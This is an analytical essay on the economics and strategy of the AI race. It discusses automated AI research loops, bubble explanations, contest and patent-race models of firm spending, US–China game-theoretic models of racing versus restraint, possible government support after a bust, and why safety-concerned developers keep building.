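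Even a loop that passed the test might stall. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that process's compute to zero would halve the total, but progress would stop until somebody improved the other process. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow progress. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. An AI that produced ten times as many ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them.

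For superintelligence, the loop's most important limitation is that it needs only a narrow set of abilities. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms, and at other work whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming, without getting much better at running a company or judging a legal dispute. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration even if these broader abilities don't accelerate similarly. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has avoided this problem.

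Ordinary products also feed a slower loop, in which a better model brings in revenue, the revenue buys compute, and the compute trains a better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. A developer could therefore keep moving towards more capable AI while thinking only about next year's sales. A bust would weaken this loop directly, because developers' budgets still come largely from investors. It would have less effect if progress could keep accelerating on the chips developers already had.

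### Other explanations of where the money is

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that most of the value comes from more capable models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. On this view, a developer would do better to make its models dependable and help customers reorganise than to pursue superintelligence. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is consistent with this view. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

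If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, customers should be content with older models once they have built their work around them, and revenue should grow mainly as more firms do the same. So far, Anthropic's sales don't fit this pattern, since most come from models less than six months old. But slow adoption doesn't rule out a race for better models, because firms may take years to use AI well and still prefer the best model available whenever they sign a contract.

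A more cynical explanation is that investors only need buyers who believe in superintelligence. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* argues that investors engineered the boom to get the largest share-sale payday in history. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The essay compares AI developers to Uber, the taxi-app company, whose investors wanted a lucrative share sale even though it had lost $33 billion over fourteen years. OpenAI's valuation rose from $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in September 2025 while the company was losing money. The essay argues that today's models only match statistical patterns and can't lead to superintelligence by 2028, which the valuations require.

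Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so the essay's claim that AI companies had never offered products that enough people would pay for is out of date. The share-sale motive is still plausible, and it would explain why a company might talk about superintelligence more than it works on it. After the share sale, heavy selling by founders and early investors, together with cuts to long-term research, would support the essay's account, while continued spending on research that won't produce a product for years would count against it.

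METR's findings are already some evidence against the idea that Anthropic is inflating its progress to sell shares. A company doing that would hardly play its progress down, yet METR said Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic did announce that it had met its threshold only nine days before its shares were due to start trading, which might have excited investors, but the announcement also committed the company to more security and monitoring.

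Investors may not decide whether a lab pursues superintelligence. As thezvi explains, Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so shareholders who wanted only profitable products couldn't outvote them. Altman has said he doesn't care whether OpenAI burns $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it can pay its bills on the way to AGI. If he means it, OpenAI needs enough profit or investor confidence to keep going, but superintelligence doesn't have to be its most profitable option.

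Smaller, specialised models might also be a better business than general ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a general model costs $6 billion to develop and a specialised model for one kind of work costs $100 million. A developer could then build 60 specialised models for the price of the general one. If most of the spending on AI came from fewer than 60 kinds of work, and the specialised models did them equally well, the general model would be a waste of money. General models make the most sense where jobs are varied or unpredictable, since nobody can build a separate model for every situation.

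On Vercel, Anthropic gets most of the money although cheap open models handle most of the text, so spending there favours the expensive general models for now. Specialised models would look like the better business if customers began moving their most valuable work to them and developers of the largest models could no longer charge more than their cheaper competitors.

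## Why rival companies keep spending

A company that stops spending on AI leaves its share of the prize to its rivals, so each company can have good reason to continue even when the industry is spending too much. If a bust drove out the weaker companies, total spending would fall, but the survivors might find it worth spending more than before. They would be unlikely to do so if investors also came to think the prize was much smaller.

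### A contest in which everyone pays

Economists call a competition a contest when all the competitors pay but only some win, as in a lawsuit or an election campaign. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the standard version, which builds on work by Gordon Tullock. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends $20 billion while its rivals together spend $60 billion has a 25% chance.

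Suppose the prize is worth V. If a firm spends x while its rivals spend Y in total, then

expected profit = V × x / (x + Y) − x

Each extra dollar improves the firm's chances by less than the one before. The firm should stop when its last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal firms, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1) × x. Solving for x gives

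spending per firm = V × (n − 1) / n²

Total spending is V × (n − 1) / n, which approaches the full value of the prize, V, as the number of firms, n, grows. The following table shows the results for a prize of 100.

| Number of firms | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
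| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Five firms would do better if they all cut their spending from 16 to 8. Each would still have one chance in five of winning, and its expected profit would triple from 4 to 12. But if four of them kept to this deal, the fifth could raise its expected profit to about 19 by spending about 25. Every firm has the same incentive to break the deal, so somebody would have to enforce it.

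A firm that pauses alone does little to slow the race. If one of the five firms stopped, the other four would each raise their spending from 16 to 18.8, so total spending would fall only from 80 to about 75, or about 6%. The firm that paused would give up its expected profit.

The model does not support the stronger claim that a firm must match whatever its rivals spend. If the other four firms raised their combined spending from 64 to 81, the fifth would do best to cut its own from 16 to 9. If those four spent 100 or more, the fifth should drop out, because any chance of winning would cost more than it was worth.

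### What a bust would do to the contest

Suppose a bust removes three of the five firms and the remaining two spend 25 each. Total spending falls from 80 to 50, but each survivor spends over 50% more than before. The size of the largest budgets may matter more for superintelligence than the total. Rival firms often pay separately for the same discoveries, and two firms with half the chips each can't train the model that one firm could train with all of them.

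If investors also halve their estimate of the prize, the two survivors spend 12.5 each, and the total falls to 25. Each survivor spends more than the original 16 only if it still values the prize at more than 64.

A smaller prize alone would also drive firms out. Suppose each of the five could make a profit of 4 by using its staff and money for something else. With a prize of 100, all five are just willing to compete. If the prize fell to 50, each would expect a profit of only 2, so firms would leave until three remained, spending 11.1 each and 33 in total. Higher interest rates have a similar effect because they raise what the money could earn elsewhere.

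The firms with the highest costs would probably leave first. By Corchón's formula, if two firms have equal costs, a third that has to pay at least twice as much for the same result should spend nothing. The bank UBS expects something similar among companies that supply compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026), UBS estimates that neoclouds account for about 8% of AI capital spending, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX for 80%. It therefore considers delayed projects and consolidation more likely than a broad collapse. Neoclouds don't compete to build the best model, but if they all failed, AI capital spending would directly fall by less than a tenth.

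### Where AI differs from the simple model

The simple model assumes that firms can finance any budget they choose, which is least realistic in a bust. A survivor that wants to spend 25 can't if nobody will lend it the money. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on raising money, and therefore on economic conditions outside their control, while Meta's survival did not depend on AI, according to Lazarus's *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (2025). But most of the largest companies no longer pay for everything out of income either. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Of the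 five, only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

Corchón points out that the same equations apply if firms divide the prize in proportion to their spending, as companies sharing a market might, instead of one firm winning it all. How much firms spend therefore depends less on whether there is a single winner than on how much of the market is open to competition. If firms would keep 40 of the 100 however little they spent, they would compete only for the other 60, and five firms would spend 9.6 each.

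Firms also spend less if money has less influence on who wins. Corchón models this by raising each firm's spending to a power before calculating the shares. With a power of one half, a firm must spend four times as much as its rival to be twice as likely to win, and every firm spends half as much as in the table. This version may be more realistic if talent or luck decides who makes the next breakthrough.

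At the other extreme, the biggest spender always wins. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* treats this case as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. A rival can beat any predictable bid by bidding slightly more, so firms have to make their bids unpredictable. On average, their combined spending equals the value of the prize, but sometimes it is higher.

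Firms can also regularly spend more in total than the prize is worth if they overrate themselves. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines competitors who overestimate how much their own efforts achieve. In the example above, suppose each of five firms thinks its money is twice as effective as it is. Each then spends about 22, and together they spend 111 on a prize of 100. Each expects a profit of 11 but loses 2 on average.

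Two equally overconfident firms would also spend about 22 each, less than the 25 each that two realistic firms would spend. A firm that thinks it is comfortably ahead sees less need to spend more. If a bust reduced five overconfident firms to two, the survivors would not raise their spending. The prediction that survivors spend more therefore depends on how accurately they judge their own chances.

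Overconfidence may be one reason companies keep spending. In Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* (2026), Sam Altman says he isn't worried about OpenAI's plans for buying compute but is "worried about the world's compute buildout plans". OpenAI could be the exception, but he would probably say the same if he were overconfident. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* cites laboratory experiments in which people often spend more in contests than standard theory predicts. Those players compete for small sums, however, and company boards may be more careful with billions.

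### Patent races and AI races

The same formula can describe a patent race. Suppose every billion dollars of yearly research spending brings the same small chance of a breakthrough. A firm that spends three times as much as its only rival is then three times as likely to make the breakthrough first, so it has a 75% chance of winning. Corchón cites two papers that derive this kind of contest from patent races and innovation tournaments.

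The value of being first to develop superintelligence depends on how long rivals take to catch up and what the winner can do in the meantime. No law would give the winner a monopoly lasting years, as patent law does for the winner of a patent race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first AI, which it assumes will be extremely powerful. The teams compete by cutting safety precautions instead of by spending money. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds AI first, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.

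Suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 1, no team knows its own or any rival's capability, and each team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With n teams, the chance of disaster is then (n − 1) / n, or 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Firms in the standard contest together spend the same fraction of the prize. In both models, competitors give up something they value for a better chance of winning, and they give up more of it when they have more rivals.

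If the teams mind each other's success only half as much, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Knowing each other's capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams that consider each other's success as bad as a disaster, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close have more reason to cut corners.

A bust that reduced the number of teams would therefore usually make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

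But the model is poor evidence that companies will keep racing through a bust, since its teams can't drop out or run out of money.

### What executives say about spending too little

Executives have said for years that they would rather spend too much than too little. When an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry was about to build too many data centres, he replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Transcript*, 2024). He reasoned that Google could use any surplus capacity elsewhere in its business.

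Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to plan for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three. He added that the risk for a company like Meta was probably in "not being aggressive enough", Sherwood News reported.

Whether he is right depends on how likely early superintelligence is and how much being late would cost. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving early, and building for it wastes $200 billion if it doesn't. The expected waste is $180 billion, so building early is worthwhile only if being late would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion. If Meta could use half of the surplus productively, that threshold would fall to $900 billion.

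Zuckerberg expected Meta to use any surplus capacity. According to Gizmodo's *Zuck Acknowledges Meta Might Not Use AI Investments for New AI* (2025), he told investors that at worst Meta might have to slow construction for a while until it needed everything it had built. Waiting like this is plausible for a company with a large advertising business, but harder for a developer that has borrowed against AI revenue it hasn't earned yet.

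Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in December 2025 that companies, including his own, risked overextending themselves, and that competition with each other and with authoritarian countries put them under pressure to push on. Andy Jassy of Amazon denied in April 2026 that there was a bubble, at least for Amazon, and said he expected attractive returns. Executives who have to justify huge budgets have a reason to say that spending less would be riskier. Amodei's remark is better evidence of competitive pressure because he was also admitting something that investors would rather not hear.

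Investors can also punish a company for spending too much or too little. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in extended trading in October 2026 after it reported that it had missed forecasts for profit and revenue and spent $9.07 billion more cash in the quarter than it brought in, according to The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The article adds that investors in the sector worried about overspending but also about falling behind by spending too little.

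Google's search business shows how rivals can push a company into a change it might otherwise delay. UBS notes that Alphabet's search revenue grew more slowly even though the number of searches grew at the fastest rate in five years, partly because AI Mode, Google's AI version of search, earned less. Without competitors, Google could have protected its income by introducing AI more slowly. But it could lose that revenue anyway if it delays and users switch to ChatGPT.

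Another possibility is that companies are spending mainly because the investment pays. According to Globes' *ביל אקמן במכתב אופטימי לעתיד ה־AI* (2026), Bill Ackman's investment firm Pershing Square, which has a stake in the answer, told its shareholders on November 2, 2026 that the hyperscalers were spending to grow and not merely to defend themselves. Its letter cites Jassy's explanation that Amazon buys servers only a few months before using them, earns the money back in a little under three years and can use them for at least five or six. Amazon can therefore adjust its orders as demand changes, although it must start paying for the buildings about two years ahead.

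If Pershing Square is right, spending would continue without rivalry but fall if customers lost interest. Both explanations are probably partly true. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth is a good reason to build data centres whatever Microsoft does, but it doesn't explain why a company would build for superintelligence before knowing when, or whether, it will arrive.

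### Whether it pays to be first

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies spend because they believe finishing first would be decisive, whether or not that is true. Leading developers say AGI could decide the fate of humanity, and if they mean it, they will compete as though the prize were enormous.

In the contest model, a firm's spending depends on what it thinks the prize is worth. Suppose there are two firms, and each would spend 25 if both valued the prize at 100. If one values it at 200 instead, that firm spends about 44 and the other cuts its spending only slightly, to about 22. Their total is about 67, a third more than before. One company with very high hopes can therefore keep its rivals spending even if they don't share those hopes.

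Trout adds that start-ups must grow to survive. One that falls behind may lose its backers and have to close, or sell itself to owners who will push harder. Founders may therefore worry more about falling behind than about wasting money.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, which gives Trout an interest in finding that competition distorts companies' decisions. Most of the evidence for the leaders' beliefs comes from their public statements, which also serve as advertising. Still, the companies' enormous research budgets fit the argument, though strong customer demand could explain some of the spending.

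The belief looks doubtful on the record so far. Epoch AI's data show that the most capable model at any time has held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and even open models are only about four months behind. Google's position has also shifted quickly. In July 2026 analysts were asking Pichai whether Google had lost the lead to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* (2026). Three months later he announced a new model and told them that Google was again "leading at the frontier". That was his own assessment, but customers and investors clearly had not given up on Google.

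Leads are probably short because knowledge spreads. Trout notes that an early research lead can reinforce itself, but mainly when little of the knowledge leaks to competitors, and that ideas and algorithms leak more easily than other assets. But a ranking of public models leaves out unreleased ones. Anthropic, for example, has had better models in-house than it has released, so a developer could be ahead for much longer than the seven weeks its public model spends in first place.

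Short leads should weaken the motive to spend if companies are competing for ordinary revenue. The $6 billion model in the earlier example would earn only about $1.6 billion from a seven-week lead. A company could let others make the expensive discoveries and follow a few months later at lower cost. But if every company did this, nobody would make the discoveries, and a company that decided to pursue them could expect a longer lead.

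But short leads also suggest that the competitors are evenly matched, which encourages them to spend. Two equal firms competing for a prize worth 100 would spend 50 in total. If one had to pay four times as much as the other for the same result, they would spend only 32, because the weaker firm would be unlikely to win and the stronger firm would need to spend less to stay ahead. When first place changes hands every few weeks, most of the leading developers can reasonably hope to win it back.

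Automated research could make a lead of a few weeks matter much more. Suppose a developer automates its research with AI and begins to progress ten times as fast, and a rival does the same seven weeks later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 70 weeks at the old pace. If both continue at the new pace, the rival still reaches each milestone only seven weeks after the leader, but the gap between their models at any moment is ten times as large as it was before they automated.

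This doesn't make the lead permanent by itself. The leader would have to use its temporary advantage to stop the rival from catching up, perhaps by buying up scarce chips, winning customers who then found it hard to leave, or persuading a government to restrict competitors. If it succeeded, whoever was ahead at the right moment would stay ahead, however often the lead had changed before. Each developer would have a reason to stay near the front even while every lead was short and unprofitable, because nobody knows when that moment will come.

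Even a small chance of a permanent lead can justify a lot of spending. If the chance is 2% and a permanent lead would be worth $5 trillion, competing for it is like competing for a $100 billion prize. If investors lowered their estimate to 1%, that prize would fall to $50 billion and, with the same number of firms, spending on the contest would also halve. Past leads are little help in deciding between 1% and 2%, because no developer has yet fully automated its research.

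## Why rival states keep pushing

Governments could keep AI development going after private investors lost interest, because they can fund it from taxes and borrowing and don't need to make a profit. So far, though, the American government has spent very little on AI compared with companies. Rivalry gives the United States and China a reason to spend more, and that reason is strongest if they think the race carries little danger, because each then expects to do better by racing, whatever the other does. If they think the danger is large, both may prefer to hold back, provided each trusts the other to do the same.

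### What governments hope to gain

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the first country to develop AGI could gain a military advantage, diplomatic leverage, new markets and influence over technical standards. They cite an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. President Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for superintelligence, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

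Governments also want to depend less on foreign suppliers. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of a November interview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips and calls this dependence a strategic vulnerability. China is in a worse position because American law also bars it from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Of these motives, only the military one clearly leads to superintelligence. A country can become more independent by building chip factories, and it can get much of the economic growth by making good use of AI that others developed. But a slightly better weapon or code-breaking system may defeat a slightly worse one, so armed forces, like share traders, have no obvious stopping point.

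### A race between two states

People who favour racing usually argue that if we don't build it, somebody worse will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed.

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers below show what a state gains if nothing goes wrong.

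| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 10 | 3 |

Without any danger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets a payoff of 10 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races too. Both states therefore race and get 3 each, although they would each get 4 if both held back.

Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a chance p of causing a disaster that costs each state 100 in place of its gain. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when

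10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p > 4

which means that p must be below 6/110, or about 5.5%. If the rival races, racing is always better, because the state faces the same danger either way and might as well compete for the 3. At a 10% chance of disaster, for example, a state expects to lose 7.3 if both race and 10 if only its rival does.

When the chance of disaster is above 5.5%, then, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. The greater the danger, the less trust restraint requires. At a 6% chance of disaster, a state should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. At 10% it needs to be only 35% sure, and at 20% only 13%.

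The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer doubled the chance of disaster, joining a rival's race would make sense only if the chance with one racer was below about 2.8%. The claim that a state must always race if its rival does therefore depends on the first racer creating all the danger.

### What the published models conclude

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, also assume that one reckless country endangers both as much as two would. In their model, two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to develop AGI first. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

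(gain in the chance of being first) × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost of the danger

Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and that a country which accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating is worth 20 to that country, which is 25% of the 80-point gap between first and second. If the danger reduces the outcome's value to each country by less than 20, both accelerate. If the reduction is larger, they can either both accelerate or both hold back, as in the example above.

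The RAND researchers also examine a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the danger lowers the payoff by only 5, so accelerating alone is worth 15 when AGI arrives, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. Countries will hold back if caution earns them at least 1.7 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, that difference has to be at least 15. By this reasoning, an investment bust could make restraint easier if it reduced what countries earned by rushing, while a belief that AGI was close would make restraint harder.

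Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat works only if they can detect cheating, which is why the researchers emphasize verification so heavily. They leave out the possibility that nobody ever develops AGI and assume that both governments see the dangers and rewards the same way.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the assumptions that make racing attractive: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states want to survive. On those assumptions, a state about to lose the race has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a problem of trust and that restraint is in both sides' interests. In the two-state example, a 2% chance of losing control of the AI would not alone stop the race. Adding a 4% chance of war brings the chance of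 disaster to almost 6%, which is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that states will threaten each other and proposes that they use those threats to deter any rival's bid for dominance. States would be ready to sabotage such a bid with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. In the example, if sabotage would stop a lone racer more than 60% of the time and leave it with nothing, the racer's expected gain would fall from 10 to below 4. It would then do better to hold back, even if the technology itself were perfectly safe. But the racer's rival would have to find the project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

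*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a moratorium. It models two states, a leader and a laggard. Each either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses until superintelligence can be built safely. The danger depends on which state wins, so a state that pauses makes the world safer even if its rival races. The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

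For two evenly matched states, when the winner takes everything and is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

If the loser keeps 30% of the value, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes a pause more attractive.

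A clear lead changes the result. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, it should pause once the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.4 times the value of winning, even if the laggard is racing. The laggard should keep racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports Trump's claim that the United States is "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking". If he is right, the United States is in a better position to pause than China is, although people more often cite the lead as a reason to speed up and protect it.

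Roussel and colleagues optimistically assume that a pause removes all the danger. They also assume that one of the states eventually wins, so their moratorium only delays superintelligence. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

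All of these models allow for mutual restraint if states fear disaster enough. They disagree mainly about whether states do, which mathematics can't settle.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump appears to think the danger is small. In September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Days later he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls and outside auditors, so a company could follow it fully and still build superintelligence as fast as possible.

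He has since softened a little. Asked in November whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said they were manageable, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mehr News Agency's *چراغ سبز ترامپ برای همکاری با دموکراتها در حوزه هوش مصنوعی*. He added that he had no problem with safety frameworks and would work with Democrats on them, as long as the rules didn't put America second to China. In the two-state example, a government would behave this way if it put the chance of disaster below 5.5%.

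The two governments are at least talking. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology. After another meeting in November, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies* (2026). Talks like these could build some of the trust that restraint requires, but neither government has publicly promised to slow down.

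Verifying such a promise would be hard. TRT Haber's *ABD Hazine Bakanı* reports that advanced Nvidia chips have reached China despite the American ban, and that Bessent acknowledges the controls leak significantly. If the United States cannot keep track of chips designed by an American company, it would struggle to check what a rival was doing with chips in secret data centres.

American chip policy also doesn't look like that of a country convinced the winner will take everything. Since January 2026, the government has approved some sales of AI chips to China case by case in return for an estimated 15–20% of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). These chips still help a rival, even though they aren't the most advanced. But in November the government began requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of compute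 to Chinese companies.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for an American race depends on China racing too. China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Abraham and colleagues likewise cite evidence that China may be focusing on widespread use of AI while the United States focuses on the most capable models. The Chinese government's main AI plan, "AI Plus", published in August 2025, fits this description. It sets targets for AI use by people and industries, including more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027.

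The best-known evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence comes from a company, Alibaba. Its head, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. The five largest American hyperscalers together spend more than four times as much on property and equipment in a single quarter. Trump says that Xi has adopted the term "super intelligence", but that shows little about what China is building.

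China has also spent heavily to become independent of foreign chips, including through a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that it set up in 2024. Domestic chips could run ordinary products or train a superintelligence, so the spending is consistent with either aim. A country that follows closely and builds up its own supply of chips can also put off deciding whether to race. Open models are only about four months behind the best, so China could start racing later without having fallen far behind.

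If China isn't racing, the United States can't justify racing by saying it has no choice. It might still want the larger prize, but in the two-state example, racing alone makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 5.5%.

However, a mistaken belief can be enough to start a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who recount this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), didn't think the United States and China were in a race at the time. But if Chinese officials mistook the recommendation for American policy, their best response in the two-state example would be to race, and the Americans would then be right to race too.

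### Who would pay after a bust

A government that wanted to keep AI development going in a bust could buy more AI services, pay subsidies, take shares in companies, lend them money, or guarantee their debts. Some bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave have recently yielded close to 18% a year, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. If a guarantee let a company borrow $10 billion at 5% instead of 18%, the company would save $1.3 billion a year in interest, but taxpayers would bear the loss if it failed.

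The American government already owns shares in 41 companies, for which it has committed about $10 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The five largest hyperscalers spend that much on property and equipment in about four days. Most of the government's money went to the chip maker Intel. Intel's $8.9 billion consisted of $5.7 billion in grants the government had already awarded but not paid, plus $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

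No American official appears to have offered AI companies rescue money since their shares began to fall in October 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent played down the idea of "systemic" risks from the AI boom that month, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026). In November he blamed the falling market partly on the Federal Reserve and the Democrats, and said that demand for Nvidia's chips was nearly unlimited. If he believes that, he has little reason to prepare a rescue.

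According to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*, Trump said in October that he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but he ruled out nationalising them. In November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, was already reporting on possible stakes in June, so these ideas weren't a response to the falling market. Government stakes also wouldn't necessarily bring the companies any money. In July, for example, Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI so that the public could share in its gains.

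The government's most dramatic intervention involved no public money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after Trump publicly called for his return. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion that day, and critics see the episode as the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Huang denies that Trump put pressure on the board. Either way, investors may now expect the government to do more if Nvidia gets into serious trouble.

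Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, who are critics of the industry, argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that looser rules already amount to a "covert" government bailout, though they use the word "bailout" broadly. The Senate has passed a bill that would help companies build data centres, financial regulators have relaxed requirements for some data-centre debt, and the White House has asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. Permits are useful while local opposition is holding up construction, and The Vanguard USA reports more than 500 local moratoriums on data centres. Permits would help much less in a bust, because companies would lack the money to build.

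Other policies could make a bust worse. To keep the technology from China, Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, though he hadn't discussed it with his staff, and only Congress can impose taxes. Companies that can't build abroad and face local opposition at home may build less.

A government could keep development going without replacing all the private money. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. That is roughly 4% of the American military budget, so the United States could afford to support one or two frontier developers for years if it considered them essential to its defence. The president couldn't easily do this alone, as with Intel, because there are few unspent grants of that size to redirect. Congress would have to approve the money. Democrats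 won large majorities in both houses in November after voters turned against data centres, and they would want something in return.

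## Why developers who fear the technology still build it

Government or investor money keeps AI development going only if developers want to continue, and many say they fear what they are building. In 2026 they delayed some of their work by weeks or months because of the danger. None has agreed to a longer delay unless its rivals do the same.

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, gave a similar estimate and resigned in September, while Hubinger stayed. So whether somebody keeps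 building AI depends partly on what they think would happen if they stopped.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They said they left to start a company that put safety first, and they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The argument for doing so has four premises:

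1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The danger depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. We would be more careful than the developers who would otherwise be in front.
4. A developer at or near the front can influence how the others behave.

It follows that a careful developer should build powerful AI, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

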